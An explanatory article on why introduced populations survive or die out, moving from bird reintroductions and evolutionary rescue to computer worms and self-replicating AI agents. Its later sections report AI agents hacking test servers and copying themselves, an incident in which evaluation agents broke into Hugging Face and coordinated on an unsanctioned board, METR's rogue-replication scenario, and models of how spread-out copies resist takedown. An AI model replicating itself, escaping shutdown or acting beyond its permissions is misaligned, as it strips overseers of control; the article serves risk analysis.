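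On some islands, far fewer animals are enough. *Successful island reintroductions of New Zealand robins and saddlebacks* (Taylor, Jamieson and Armstrong, 2005) compared 31 releases of 5 to 188 birds. Twenty-six populations survived and grew, including five that began with fewer than 15 birds, and the number released had no significant effect. Introduced mammals caused four of the five extinctions. With only five failures, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect of the number released. But simulations based on two of the populations suggested that even a group of two males and two females would have a negligible risk of dying out through chance in individual births and deaths. Birds on a small island can't wander too far apart to find mates, and these populations had low death rates and bred quickly.

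Managers' decisions can also hide or exaggerate the effect of release size. They may release more animals where a project is going badly, as on Kapiti, which had rats. Managers released 366 birds there between 1981 and 1989, compared with 29 on Cuvier. In a data set of only those two islands, releasing more birds would appear to cause failure.

Stopping early has the opposite effect. If managers give up when the first group dies but keep adding to groups that survive, successful reintroductions will have larger release totals than failed ones. Acclimatization societies produced the same pattern when they kept importing birds after a species had established.

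Declaring success early can also make the number of animals released look more important than it is. If 10 percent of the animals die each year and none breed, a release of 100 will still have about 35 survivors after ten years, while a release of ten will have three or four. A surveyor might call the first a success and the second a failure, although both populations are dying out.

Rarity can also exaggerate the effect of release size. Game animals are usually easy to obtain in large numbers, and their releases succeeded far more often than those of threatened species in the 1989 survey. Large founding groups are often impractical for rare species (Van Houtan et al., 2009). Part of the advantage of large releases may therefore arise because they more often involve common species. Wolf, Garland and Griffith still found an effect of numbers after controlling for whether a species was game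 or threatened, so rarity is unlikely to explain all of the advantage.

A manager with few animals may therefore gain more from fixing the cause of the decline than from finding more founders. On Rakitū, an island northeast of Auckland, conservationists eradicated the rats in 2018 and waited until June 2025 to release saddlebacks, according to the Department of Conservation's *Tīeke return! Remote Hauraki Gulf Island thriving after rat eradication* (2025). They released 40 birds, about a sixth as many as were released unsuccessfully on Kapiti in the early 1980s.

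## Evolutionary rescue of populations that would otherwise die out

The simplest model of establishment assumes fixed birth and death rates, so a population whose deaths exceed its births always dies out, however many founders it has. Real populations can adapt, however, and evolutionary rescue occurs when a declining population survives by adapting before it dies out. This could let a species establish in a place that is too cold, dry or salty for the first arrivals.

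### The race between decline and adaptation

According to Chevin and Bridle's *Impacts of limits to adaptation on population and community persistence* (2025), Richard Gomulkiewicz and Robert Holt modelled this race in the 1995 paper that introduced the term "evolutionary rescue". Holt and Gomulkiewicz explain the model again in *Conservation Implications of Niche Conservatism and Evolution in Heterogeneous Environments*.

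Suppose a population suddenly faces colder winters, and its average cold tolerance is too low. Individuals leave fewer than one surviving offspring each on average, so the population shrinks. The hardier ones leave more offspring, which raises the average tolerance a little each generation. If this continues long enough, the average individual more than replaces itself and the population grows again. A graph of its size over time is U-shaped. At the bottom of the U, the population is so small that chance in individual births and deaths can wipe it out even if it has become well adapted.

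In the model, the average number of surviving offspring per individual in generation t is:

W = Wmax · exp(−½ · M · k^(2t))

Wmax is the average once the trait has reached its best value, M measures how far the population starts from that value, and k is the share of the gap that remains after each generation. The more heritable the trait, the smaller k is.

With Wmax = 1.1, M = 1 and k = 0.9, each individual at first leaves only 0.67 offspring. The population shrinks for eight generations, to 25 percent of its original size, and then recovers. If the trait is half as heritable, k is 0.95, the decline lasts 17 generations, and the population falls to 7 percent. A population of 1,000 would fall to about 250 in the first case and 73 in the second, and a founding group of 100 would fall to 25 or 7. The model treats numbers as continuous, so it can't show how often such a small group would die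 out.

*Predicting the contribution of single trait evolution to rescuing a plant population* modeled how early snowmelt would affect 200 plants of a species that cannot fertilize itself. Without evolution, fewer than two plants would remain by the 38th generation. With the strongest natural selection the researchers had observed, the population would fall to about 20 and then recover. But when they simulated individual plants and added chance variation in births and deaths, four of ten populations died out within 75 generations.

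### Rescue by new mutations

A single mutation can turn a population's decline into growth, as when bacteria become resistant to an antibiotic. Orr and Unckless (2008), in *Population Extinction and the Genetics of Adaptation*, calculated how often such a mutation should save a population.

Suppose a population of N individuals shrinks by a fraction r each generation, and each individual has a chance u of producing a mutant whose descendants grow in number. About N·u mutants appear in the first generation, N·u·(1 − r) in the second, N·u·(1 − r)² in the third, and so on. The total never exceeds about N·u/r, because the population producing the mutants is dying out.

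Most of these mutants die out by chance while they are still rare. When g is small, each has a chance of about 2g of founding a lasting line. (The earlier birth-and-death formula gives about half that, because individuals in that model vary more in how many offspring they leave.) The population dies out only if every mutant fails, so:

probability of rescue = 1 − (1 − 2g)^(N·u/r) ≈ 1 − exp(−2·N·u·g/r)

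If u = 0.00001, r = 0.1 and g = 0.05, a population of 1,000 produces an average of 0.1 mutants before it disappears. Each mutant has about a 10 percent chance of lasting, so the chance of rescue is about 1 percent. A population of 100,000 produces an average of ten mutants and has a 63 percent chance of rescue. The table keeps u and g the same and varies the rest.

| Initial population | Declines 1% per generation | Declines 10% | Declines 50% |
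|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 1% | 0.2% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 10% | 2% |
| 100,000 | Nearly 100% | 63% | 18% |
| 1,000,000 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | 86% |

If the mutation gives a fixed advantage over the other individuals, a faster decline reduces the chance of rescue by more than the table shows, because the mutants also multiply more slowly. In one example from Orr and Unckless, with 10,000 individuals and a mutation rate of one in a million, doubling the decline from 1 to 2 percent per generation cuts the chance of rescue from 3.9 to 1.0 percent.

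Rescue usually begins early, when there are still many individuals to mutate. When populations shrink by 10 percent per generation, half of the mutations that save them arise within about seven generations.

By these numbers, rescue is unlikely for most introduced species. With the rates in the first example, a group of 20 founders has a 0.02 percent chance of rescue, and people would need to make about 3,500 such releases for an even chance that at least one succeeds.

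The formula is for organisms with one copy of each gene, such as bacteria. For animals and plants with two copies, N becomes 2N, provided that one copy of the mutation is enough to help. Orr and Unckless also assumed that crowding does not slow population growth until the population reaches a fixed ceiling. When they simulated two more gradual kinds of crowding, rescue was less likely, because crowding slowed the mutants' spread in the early generations, when most mutants appear.

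### Variants already in the population

A population may already contain the variant it needs to survive. If a fraction p of its N individuals carry the variant when the decline begins, the chance that at least one copy founds a lasting line is 1 − exp(−2·N·p·g). With g = 0.05, about 30 copies (N·p = 30) give a 95 percent chance of survival. Thirty copies are 3 percent of a population of 1,000 but 0.03 percent of a population of 100,000.

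Orr and Unckless (2014) point out in *The Population Genetics of Evolutionary Rescue* that an existing variant is more likely than a new mutation to save the population if p is greater than u/r. In the first example, u/r is one in 10,000, so even a very rare variant can matter more than all future mutations. An existing variant also lets recovery start without waiting for a mutation, so the population does not shrink as far.

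How common the variant is depends on whether it was harmful before conditions changed. In one of the 2008 examples, again with 10,000 individuals, the chance of rescue by the existing variant is 10.5 percent if it used to make no difference and 2.2 percent if it was slightly harmful. The chance from new mutations alone is 3.9 percent.

For this reason, extinction risk can sometimes rise with population size, as *Surviving environmental change* shows by adding random changes in gene frequency to the model. Selection keeps a slightly harmful variant rare in a large population, but it can become common by chance in a very small one.

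Founders carry only a sample of the genetic variation in their source population. If a useful variant makes up 0.1 percent of the gene copies there, only about 2 percent of groups of ten animals will include it. A single copy then has about a 10 percent chance of lasting, so the overall chance of rescue is about 0.2 percent, ten times the chance from new mutations.

### Experiments with yeast and bacteria

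Extinction is partly a matter of luck, so researchers need many populations to measure its probability. In 2009, Graham Bell and Andrew Gonzalez exposed hundreds of yeast populations to normally lethal concentrations of salt, using a robot to handle them. Larger populations survived more often. According to Chevin and Bridle, this was because the yeast from which all the populations came already contained a rare variant that larger samples were more likely to include.

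Bell and Gonzalez then followed more than 2,000 yeast populations for many generations. According to McGill University, where both worked, survival depended on how severe the salt stress was, how quickly it increased, and whether the yeast had met salt before. Lindsey, Gallie and colleagues' main finding in *Evolutionary rescue from extinction is contingent on a lower rate of environmental change* (2013) was also that speed matters. A gradual change keeps the population large for longer, which leaves more time for useful mutations to appear.

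Ramsayer, Kaltz and Hochberg (2013), in *Evolutionary rescue in populations of Pseudomonas fluorescens across an antibiotic gradient*, exposed bacteria to an antibiotic. Larger populations were more likely to survive, and those that survived shrank and then recovered, following the predicted U-shape. Because larger populations usually contain more variation, the researchers also varied initial diversity while keeping population size constant. The more diverse populations survived more often.

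These results match the theory well, but microbes are the easiest case for it. They are numerous and reproduce quickly, and often they don't really decline. Chevin and Bridle note that in many of the experiments the stress only slows growth, and a population dies out because it can't replace the cells lost each time researchers move a small sample to fresh liquid.

### Three kinds of rescue in flour beetles

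Flour beetles are closer to most introduced species, since they reproduce sexually and researchers can keep them in groups of a few dozen. In 2015, Ruth Hufbauer, Brett Melbourne and colleagues used them to separate three ways a struggling population might survive. In demographic rescue, new arrivals raise the population's numbers. In genetic rescue, the arrivals bring new genetic variants, which reduce inbreeding and can speed up adaptation. In evolutionary rescue, in the strict sense, the population adapts using the genetic variation it already has.

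The researchers moved 244 populations of 50 or 150 beetles to a difficult environment and followed them for six generations. Some populations received no migrants, some received genetically similar beetles, and others received genetically distinct ones. Similar migrants increase a population's size but add little new genetic variation, so any further benefit from distinct migrants must come from their genes.

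University of Colorado Boulder's *Rescuing species from extinction* (2015) reports that a few distinct migrants reduced the risk of extinction and greatly increased population size. Colorado State University's *Using beetles to learn how to save endangered species* reports that one to three distinct migrant beetles were enough for both small and large populations to be growing rapidly two generations later. The large populations also benefited somewhat from migrants similar to their existing members.

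This supports the earlier suggestion that repeated releases help partly through the genes they bring. But the experiment can't show how much of the improvement was adaptation. Hufbauer thinks the new genes probably both helped the beetles adapt and reduced inbreeding, and less inbreeding would have helped in any environment. Melbourne told the journalist Marshall (2015) that the results may not apply to every species.

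Another flour-beetle experiment measured adaptation more directly, by preventing it in some populations. *The power of evolutionary rescue is constrained by genetic load* describes populations founded by 10 or 40 beetles in two new environments, one of them poor in food. In some of these populations, researchers replaced every beetle each generation with one from a large population living in the original environment, which kept the numbers the same but removed any adaptation.

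For four or five generations, the populations that could evolve died out less often and grew larger than those that could not. Then their performance declined, which a three-generation experiment would have missed. Performance recovered when the researchers mixed beetles from different surviving populations, which suggests that the decline came from harmful variants that had become common by chance while each population was small.

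A small founding group can also have less chance of rescue later because it lacks variation. In *Population demographic history and evolutionary rescue*, Olazcuaga, Lincke and colleagues (2023) created 80 flour-beetle populations, some of which had been through an intermediate or severe drop in numbers, and then moved them to a stressful environment. Populations that had been through a drop were more likely to die out, and the survivors adapted more slowly.

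### Adaptation during failed outbreaks

A pathogen that jumps from animals to people is much like an introduced species. Whether it can spread depends on R0, the average number of new cases that one case causes when nobody is immune. If R0 is below 1, every outbreak dies out unless R0 rises above 1. But an outbreak may cause several cases before it dies out, and Antia, Regoes and colleagues (2003) showed in *The role of evolution in the emergence of infectious diseases* that the pathogen can adapt to people during that time.

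One infected person causes R0 further cases on average, those cause R0² more, and so on. The total number of further cases is R0/(1 − R0), which is one when R0 is 0.5 and nine when R0 is 0.9. Each case is another chance for an adapted strain to appear. The same calculation applies to a declining population, since an outbreak with an R0 of 0.9 shrinks by 10 percent per generation.

The next table assumes that each new case has a 1 in 1,000 chance of carrying an adapted strain with an R0 of 1.5. Such a strain still dies out by chance about 42 percent of the time. A spillover is one jump from an animal to a person.

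| R0 of the original strain | Further cases per spillover | Chance of an epidemic per spillover | Chance after 100 spillovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.06% | 6% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.5% | 40% |
| 0.95 | 19 | 1.0% | 63% |

Changes that leave R0 below 1 can therefore still be dangerous. If people crowd together or lose their immunity and R0 rises from 0.5 to 0.9, outbreaks still die out unless the pathogen adapts, but each is about nine times as likely to start an epidemic. Antia and colleagues gave monkeypox as an example. Smallpox vaccination also provided about 85 percent protection against monkeypox, so they expected its R0 to rise as fewer people were vaccinated. The disease, now called mpox, spread to many countries in 2022, but a virus can also cause an epidemic without adapting, if it reaches people among whom it spreads more easily.

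*Mitigating Future Respiratory Virus Pandemics* argues that many viruses must spill over into people and fail before one spreads efficiently. A long record of failed spillovers is therefore weak evidence that the next one will fail, particularly if spillovers are becoming more frequent. The record still lowers a reasonable estimate of the risk per spillover, just as thousands of failed arrivals lowered the estimated risk per arrival for the green mussel in Australia.

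Antia and colleagues note that their approach also applies to biological invasions. In an invasion, new arrivals can sustain an existing population while it adapts, as well as give the species another independent chance. Holt and Gomulkiewicz simulated small populations in a habitat where they could not survive without adapting. When the habitat was very different from their original one, most isolated populations died out, but populations that received a few immigrants every generation persisted and eventually adapted. These populations typically stayed small for a long time and then grew rapidly.

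Eight immigrants per generation made adaptation more likely than two did, mainly because they brought more variation. But once a population had adapted, further immigrants held it back slightly by competing with the residents and bringing less suitable genes.

### What limits rescue

Rescue becomes much less likely if it requires several mutations and the first ones bring no benefit. In the model of Antia and colleagues, the chance of emergence is roughly proportional to the mutation rate raised to the power of the number of mutations required. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, each additional mutation required makes emergence about a thousand times less likely, though longer chains of transmission offset part of this. Emergence is more likely if each mutation helps a little, and less likely if the intermediate forms do less well than the original. These calculations assume random mutation, so they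 would not apply directly to AI agents that can change themselves.

Some obstacles can't be overcome by any available mutation. Tropical fish released in a frozen lake would need a different physiology, which usually takes far longer to evolve than the fish would survive. Even suitable mutations may not be enough. *Failure of the fittest* (2026), a theoretical paper on asexual organisms in changing environments, finds that a new mutation's chance of establishing approaches zero in individuals whose traits are far from the best value.

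Chevin and Bridle conclude that new mutations decide a population's fate only within a fairly narrow range of stress, because populations survive milder stress without them and die out under harsher stress even with them. The range is wider when individuals can adjust without genetic change, for example by growing thicker fur in a cold winter, because this slows the population's decline. Evolution does not seem to delay extinction in the same way, since *Evolution and the duration of a doomed population* found that simulated populations that died out lasted hardly any longer with a mutation than without one.

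Rescue is also hard to demonstrate in the wild. If an introduced population shrinks and then recovers, it may have adapted, or the weather may have improved. Biologists would have to follow it for many generations to show that genetic change caused the recovery, and they may miss a brief decline. *Conservation through the lens of (mal)adaptation* calls examples from conservation rare and says the best-documented cases are rats and rabbits that adapted to the agents people used to control them. Both are abundant pests, so they had far more individuals in which a useful variant could occur than a newly introduced population of a few dozen.

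## Experience with self-copying software and AI agents

A self-copying program lasts only if it reaches new computers faster than people remove it from old ones. Programmers have written such programs for decades, leaving a long record of how they spread and die out. A computer virus attaches itself to other software and spreads when people share files or disks, while a worm copies itself between networked computers without anyone's help.

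### Why most computer viruses stayed rare

In 1991 Jeffrey Kephart and Steve White, researchers at IBM, applied the mathematics of epidemics to computer viruses. In the simplest model of this kind, an infected computer infects others at a rate β while nearly all of them are clean, and people clean each infected computer at a rate δ. If i is the infected share of all computers, then:

rate of change of i = β·i·(1 − i) − δ·i

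The virus dies out if β is less than δ. If β is greater, the infected share levels off at 1 − δ/β. The epidemic threshold is the point where the two rates are equal.

Suppose a virus's infection rate, β, is 1.2 per month and the rate at which people clean their machines, δ, is 1. The virus settles at 17 percent of computers. If people clean their machines 25 percent faster, δ rises to 1.25, above β, and the virus disappears, even though the virus is unchanged and no computer is harder to infect.

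While infections are rare, the simple model of founders applies, with new infections as births and cleanups as deaths. Even at the first pair of rates, a virus that starts on one computer therefore has an 83 percent chance of dying out.

Kephart and White (1993), in *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence*, compared epidemic models with records of virus incidents in a large, stable population of PCs. Only a small fraction of all known viruses had appeared in real incidents, partly because many were below the epidemic threshold, meaning that they were removed faster than they could spread.

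That fraction is not an establishment rate, because a list of known viruses can include some that hardly anyone released and leaves out those that died out before anyone noticed them.

The viruses that did spread grew more slowly than exponentially. Kephart and White's explanation was that people exchanged software mostly within small circles, so a virus soon ran out of clean machines nearby. They also found surprisingly few infected machines in well-protected businesses. One explanation they modelled was that staff who found an infected computer also checked the ones it had been in contact with.

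The threshold also depends on how the computers are connected. If a few machines have many more connections than the rest, a virus can persist at an infection rate that would be too low in a network with evenly spread connections, because those machines catch it repeatedly and pass it on.

White, Kephart and Chess (1995), in *Computer Viruses*, complained that technical accounts focused on how individual viruses work, while press coverage focused on isolated scares. Neither kind of account shows much about how common a virus is or whether it will last.

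### A worm that outlasted its cleanup

Conficker, a Windows worm, appeared in November 2008, about a month after Microsoft released a fix for the flaw it exploited. It infected millions of machines. In early 2009 Microsoft and other organisations formed a working group to fight it and took over the internet addresses that infected machines contacted for instructions.

Six years later, researchers at Delft University of Technology found that Conficker still infected nearly a million machines, although its makers had abandoned it. National cleanup programmes had made no visible difference. The worm survived this long without adapting because many owners never cleaned or replaced their computers.

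Conficker is famous because it spread unusually widely and lasted unusually long, which makes it a poor guide to the typical worm. It was also a small program that an ordinary PC could run without its owner noticing. An AI agent that carries its own model needs far more memory and computing power.

### Tests of AI agents before October 2026

A self-replicating AI agent is an AI system that can install and start working copies of itself on other computers without human help. It has to get access to another machine, put a model there, and run it with the software that lets it act. The copy must then be able to do the same.

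Early tests measured these abilities separately. In 2025 the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested seven leading models on RepliBench, a set of tasks related to replication. The models were good at obtaining computing power, for example by navigating the websites that rent it out. They were worse at copying themselves onto it and at keeping their access. AISI warned that a model that succeeded at every task might still be unable to complete the whole process.

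In May 2026 Palisade Research, a nonprofit, tested the whole process. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, reported that a 27-billion-parameter model broke into a test server and set up a working copy of itself in 33 percent of runs, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 did so with another company's model in 81 percent. (Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training, and their total is the usual measure of its size.)

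These rates exclude runs in which the model refused to take part. One larger model refused in 77 of 124 runs. Air and colleagues measured whether models can replicate when told to, not whether they would try to on their own.

Whether a population of copies grows depends on both the success rate per attempt and the number of attempts each copy makes before someone removes it. If 33 percent of attempts succeed, each copy must make more than three on average, or the population will shrink. In a stricter version of the test, each new copy had to start the next attack itself, and the larger model succeeded in only 2 of 32 runs. At that rate, each copy would need to make more than 16 attempts on average. Real targets would presumably be harder than the test servers, so copies would need more attempts in both cases.

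Other researchers built a prototype worm that uses an AI model and learns as it spreads (Mogensen, *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm*, June 2026). They said the prototype could help people prepare for malicious software of this kind.

### Anthropic's experiments on cheap devices

The models in Palisade's tests ran on chips made for data centres. Zhou and Freeman (2026), both at Anthropic, asked whether a smaller model could run on cheap household electronics instead. They published the results on October 12 in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*.

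| Test | Result | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Getting a 9-billion-parameter model running on unfamiliar hardware | Worked on 8 of 9 types | Covers only the setup step |
| Copying across eight simulated Android devices | GLM-5.2 reached all eight in four of five trials | The devices required no login |
| Running a 26-billion-parameter model on 15 TV boxes | Worked, but very slowly | The researchers split up the model themselves |

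GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the only open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) in the test that completed every step. Smaller models completed many of the steps separately but made mistakes when they had to combine them.

The eight devices were cloud computers running Android software behind a firewall. They were too small to run GLM-5.2, so the model that directed the copying ran on a separate server, according to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026). Switching off that server would have stopped the copying. The test shows that GLM-5.2 can direct the process, but not that a population could sustain itself on such devices.

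There were also only five trials, so the four successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 28 percent to over 99 percent. Zhou and Freeman treat the result as an upper bound on real-world success because they removed the need to log in.

Each TV box cost about $55 and had 4 gigabytes of memory. A model with 26 billion parameters takes up 13 gigabytes even when compressed to 4 bits per parameter, so no single box could hold it. The 15 boxes together produced 0.39 tokens a second, where a token is a word or part of a word. At that speed, a task requiring 20,000 tokens of reasoning and commands takes about 14 hours.

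Smaller models run faster on such hardware but are less reliable. In *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, Saxton (2026) ran a 1-billion-parameter model on a small home computer that also had 4 gigabytes of memory. He gave it a list of three devices it could control, and it reported switching on a garage light that did not exist. He tested only one model for one evening, so this is weak evidence, but mistakes like this can easily ruin a task with many steps.

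Earlier copies can also help later ones. In one of Anthropic's tests, small models left notes for their successors, and the success rate at the setup task rose from 45 percent in the first generation to as much as 84 percent in later ones, according to *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026). This happened without retraining, whereas a declining population of beetles would have to wait for a helpful mutation.

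Zhou and Freeman roughly estimate that small models will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. A small model that matched GLM-5.2 in the test would still have to get into devices that do require a login, so replication in the real world might take longer. Saxton quotes Zhou and Freeman as saying, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

### How fast such a population might grow

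Zhou and Freeman estimate that the number of infected household devices would double over a matter of days, which is slow for a worm. If it doubled every three days and nobody removed any copies, one copy would become about 1,000 in 30 days and a million in 60.

If a population doubles every three days when no copies are removed, each copy produces about 0.23 new copies a day. By Kephart and White's threshold, that population dies out if copies last less than 4.3 days on average before removal. If it doubles only once a week, the limit rises to about ten days, so slower growth gives defenders more time.

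An office with a good security team might well find a copy within ten days. The owner of a cheap TV box might never look, and the manufacturer may have stopped issuing updates. Neglected machines can stay infected for a long time, as PCs infected with Conficker did. But a TV box running an AI model may become too slow to play video, and its owner may unplug it.

### METR's account of rogue replication

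A worm runs on computers it has infected, but an AI agent might also pay for computers to run on. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, explored this possibility in a 2024 account of what it called rogue replication. Air and colleagues summarise the threat as autonomous agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown.

In METR's account, a model first gets out of its developer's control, for example because someone steals it or the developer publishes it. Copies then make money, legally or by fraud, and spend it on computing power to run more copies. Once there are many copies, they spread across hidden sites so that the authorities can't stop them all by closing one site. METR found no decisive barrier to this happening on a large scale, though it was describing future agents, not those of 2024.

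Money is the main resource in this account because it buys the hardware. The 27-billion-parameter model in Palisade's tests ran on one data-centre chip. If renting such a chip costs $2 an hour, each copy must earn $48 a day to cover its rent, and a population of 1,000 needs about $17.5 million a year. The population can grow only if the copies earn more than that. A copy that loses money must be funded from other copies' earnings or shut down.

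A worm loses computers when their owners install updates. A population of AI agents that pays for its own computing would avoid that problem, but companies could close its accounts and banks could freeze its money. If all the copies used the same provider or the same kind of fraud, one policy change could cut off most of them at once.

AI companies have since given replication less weight in their safety rules. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic at first treated the ability to replicate as a trigger for stricter safeguards, reduced it to a checkpoint in 2024, and dropped it from the thresholds for those safeguards in 2026. OpenAI moved replication to a research category, so it no longer delays a model's release.

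According to the podcast host Robert Wiblin, a later METR report concluded that models now have the means, motive and opportunity to run small rogue deployments inside AI companies. In these deployments, agents would pursue their own goals, possibly against the company's wishes. They would already have access to powerful hardware, but they would depend on the company, which could shut them down once it noticed.

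### The sceptics' case

Hardware is the biggest practical obstacle to self-copying for the most capable models. Nolan reports that some of them may have more than 5 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, a model of that size takes up more than 5,000 gigabytes, so just storing it would fill more than 60 data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Few organisations have that many chips to spare, and those that do would probably notice unauthorised use.

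This objection does not apply to small models, which is why Anthropic's experiments matter. But the models that fit on household devices are not yet capable enough to copy themselves from start to finish, and GLM-5.2, which is capable enough in a simplified test, is too large for those devices. The gap is narrowing because small models keep improving, and cheap devices may also have more memory in future.

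Copying a model also creates a lot of network traffic. At 16 bits per parameter, a model with 27 billion parameters takes up 54 gigabytes, which takes 72 minutes to send at 100 megabits per second. An ordinary worm may be thousands of times smaller. A company that monitors its network has a good chance of noticing such a large transfer, particularly from a machine that normally sends very little. Compression reduces the traffic, however. A transfer is also less likely to be noticed from a TV box than from an office computer, because many homes have nobody monitoring the network.

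Palisade's test servers were also weak targets, each with no defences and a single flaw that was fairly easy to exploit. In Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, the security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly objects that such targets are much less secure than real company networks, where ordinary monitoring could change the result.

Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, made a similar objection to Anthropic's experiments. He pointed out that the researchers' own software launched the AI programs, the programs were told to spread, and the target machines needed no password. In his view, the experiment "was engineered to succeed" and still did not show what its headline suggested.

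Kurtzer is right about the test conditions, so the results don't support any claim that these models would spread by themselves now. His point about instructions matters less for the risk of deliberate release than for the risk that a model would try to escape without being told to, because a criminal could give a model the same instructions. Anthropic's copying test did not measure the risk of an uninstructed escape.

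The sceptics also have to allow for how quickly the results are changing. One of the experts in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* said that what was new in Palisade's results was the trend. On the same task, Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6 percent of runs, while Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 81 percent. But the targets were equally easy in all the tests, so the rise may overstate the improvement against well-defended targets.

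### Incidents outside the tests

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

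The seven hundred agents were part of an evaluation that OpenAI was running, so their number does not measure replication. A company can start hundreds of copies of a model even if none of them can copy itself. The incident is better evidence that agents can get past barriers and work together than that they could survive without the company's computers.

In *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, Sourbut (2026) uses the attack to distinguish breaking into or out of a system from full escape. Break-ins and breakouts have both happened, but he still considered full escape hypothetical in October 2026. As of early December, nobody has publicly confirmed a population of AI agents that sustains itself outside a test.

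An agent that ran on two TV boxes for a weekend and then crashed could easily have gone unrecorded. A population on millions of devices would be much harder to miss, since even a slow one would leave traces in network traffic and on the machines.

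## Whether escaped AI agents would persist, and what copy numbers change

Nobody has an escaped population of AI agents to study, so forecasts of whether one would last depend on models and analogies. The simplest model of establishment is easy to apply to agents. Each new working copy is a birth, and a copy dies when someone shuts it down, its computer fails, or it can no longer pay for its server. In *Ecology of AI Agents*, Crawley and Tanaka (2026) count an agent as a member of the population only while it is running and able to help add others. This excludes stored model files and hacked computers with no agent on them.

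### Starting copies faster than defenders remove them

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, describe an agent that pays for its own copies, as in METR's account of rogue replication. They give this condition for its line of copies to persist:

rate of starting new working copies > rate of takedown

This is the same threshold as births exceeding deaths. A population that gets no new escapes and can't change must meet it to last indefinitely, but can still die out if it does. If an agent starts 1.2 copies for every one that defenders take down, the formula for founders gives a single escaped copy an 83 percent chance of dying out. *Reachability, Not Observation* (2026) reports simulations in which agents left an average of 1.1 successors each, and only 21 percent of the populations took off.

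The two rates would also change over time. A new population might spread quickly through the easiest targets and then slow down, while defenders learned to recognise it. Meeting the condition in the first week would therefore be weak evidence of meeting it over the following year.

A population that fails the condition can still take years to die out. Suppose takedowns exceed new copies by 10 percent of the population each month. On average, 1,000 copies would take nearly six years to shrink to one, and every tenfold increase in the starting number would add about two years. A large population that would otherwise die out can therefore do harm for a long time and have time to adapt.

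### Would most escapes fail?

Most introduced species die out, which suggests that most escaped AI agents would too, though the species' failure rate doesn't apply directly to agents. Recorded establishment rates range from a few percent for some ornamental plants to 79 percent for mammals, and there is no evidence showing which group AI agents resemble. Cold winters and a shortage of mates also wiped out many founding populations, and neither has an exact counterpart for software.

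Even if nearly every escape failed, repeated escapes could make an eventual success likely, as repeated introductions can for a species. The table gives the chance that at least one escape founds a lasting population, assuming the escapes are independent.

| Chance per escape | 10 escapes | 100 escapes | 300 escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 26% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | 95% |
| 10% | 65% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

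Real escapes would probably not be independent, because many would involve the same model. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that a model can't sustain itself anywhere, and that otherwise each of its escapes succeeds 2 percent of the time. The average chance is still 1 percent per escape, but the chance that at least one of 300 escapes succeeds is only about 50 percent. New models could raise the chance of success, so a hundred failures by last year's model would be weak evidence that a better one would also fail.

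Escapes that all fail can still add up to a population. Cadotte (2026), in *Evolutionary AI Control*, considers unauthorised copies that leave fewer than one successor each, so that every line dies out, while new ones keep escaping. If U is the number of unauthorised copies, b the average number of successors per copy and F the number of new escapes in each generation, then:

U in the next generation = b·U + F

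When F is constant, U settles at F/(1 − b). With ten escapes per generation and b = 0.9, that is 100 copies. This population would disappear if the escapes stopped, so it has not established by the definition used for introduced species, though someone who saw a steady count of 100 copies might think it had.

The number of unauthorised copies need not level off. In Cadotte's example, an owner allows a coding agent to copy itself for large tasks, and a small share of the copies start others outside the permitted system. If the permitted population keeps growing, the expected number of unauthorised copies eventually grows at the same rate, however reliably defenders end each line of them.

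### Is there a point of no return?

In the threshold model, an AI's ability to replicate reliably does not necessarily make server shutdowns ineffective. Each shutdown still removes a copy, and if copies start 1.2 times as fast as they disappear, raising the takedown rate by a little over 20 percent makes the population shrink. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues instead that shutdowns become ineffective once an AI can replicate reliably, and that evolution towards survival and spread could lead to a "point of no return".

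A stronger worry is that nobody could raise the rate everywhere. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out that no central party on the open internet has the standing to enforce a shutdown across all deployments, and they list rogue replication among the failures this makes possible. Qu and colleagues expect agents to spread across providers and countries, and conclude that central control "affects prevalence, not existence".

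That conclusion depends on whether the agents have a refuge. If takedowns outpace new copies everywhere, the population shrinks until it dies out. If one provider or country leaves copies alone, a population can persist there and keep sending copies elsewhere. Stricter rules in other places will then reduce the total number of copies but not eliminate them. An average takedown rate for the whole internet would not show whether such a refuge exists.

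### What more copies protect against

More copies help a population of agents survive independent losses, such as a computer crashing or an owner updating a device, but not a single event that removes every copy. If a shared flaw or a coordinated response has probability c of ending the whole population, the population's chance of survival is at most 1 − c, however many copies it has.

Nobody has measured these risks for AI agents, so the next table uses invented rates. New copies start 1.2 times as fast as defenders remove existing ones. The last two columns add a 40 percent chance of an event that wipes out every copy in a group. In the last column, the same copies are split into three equal groups, and each group faces that chance separately.

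| Copies at the start | Independent losses only | One group, 40% shared risk | Three groups, separate 40% risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 42% | 25% | 27% |
| 30 | Over 99% | 60% | 88% |
| 300 | Nearly 100% | 60% | 94% |

Thirty copies in three separate groups are more likely to survive than 300 in one. Similarly, releasing animals at several separate sites protects against a bad year at one of them. Running copies on varied hardware or under different operators would make their risks somewhat more independent. But if all the groups share a 10 percent risk of being wiped out together, the chance that any survive cannot exceed 90 percent.

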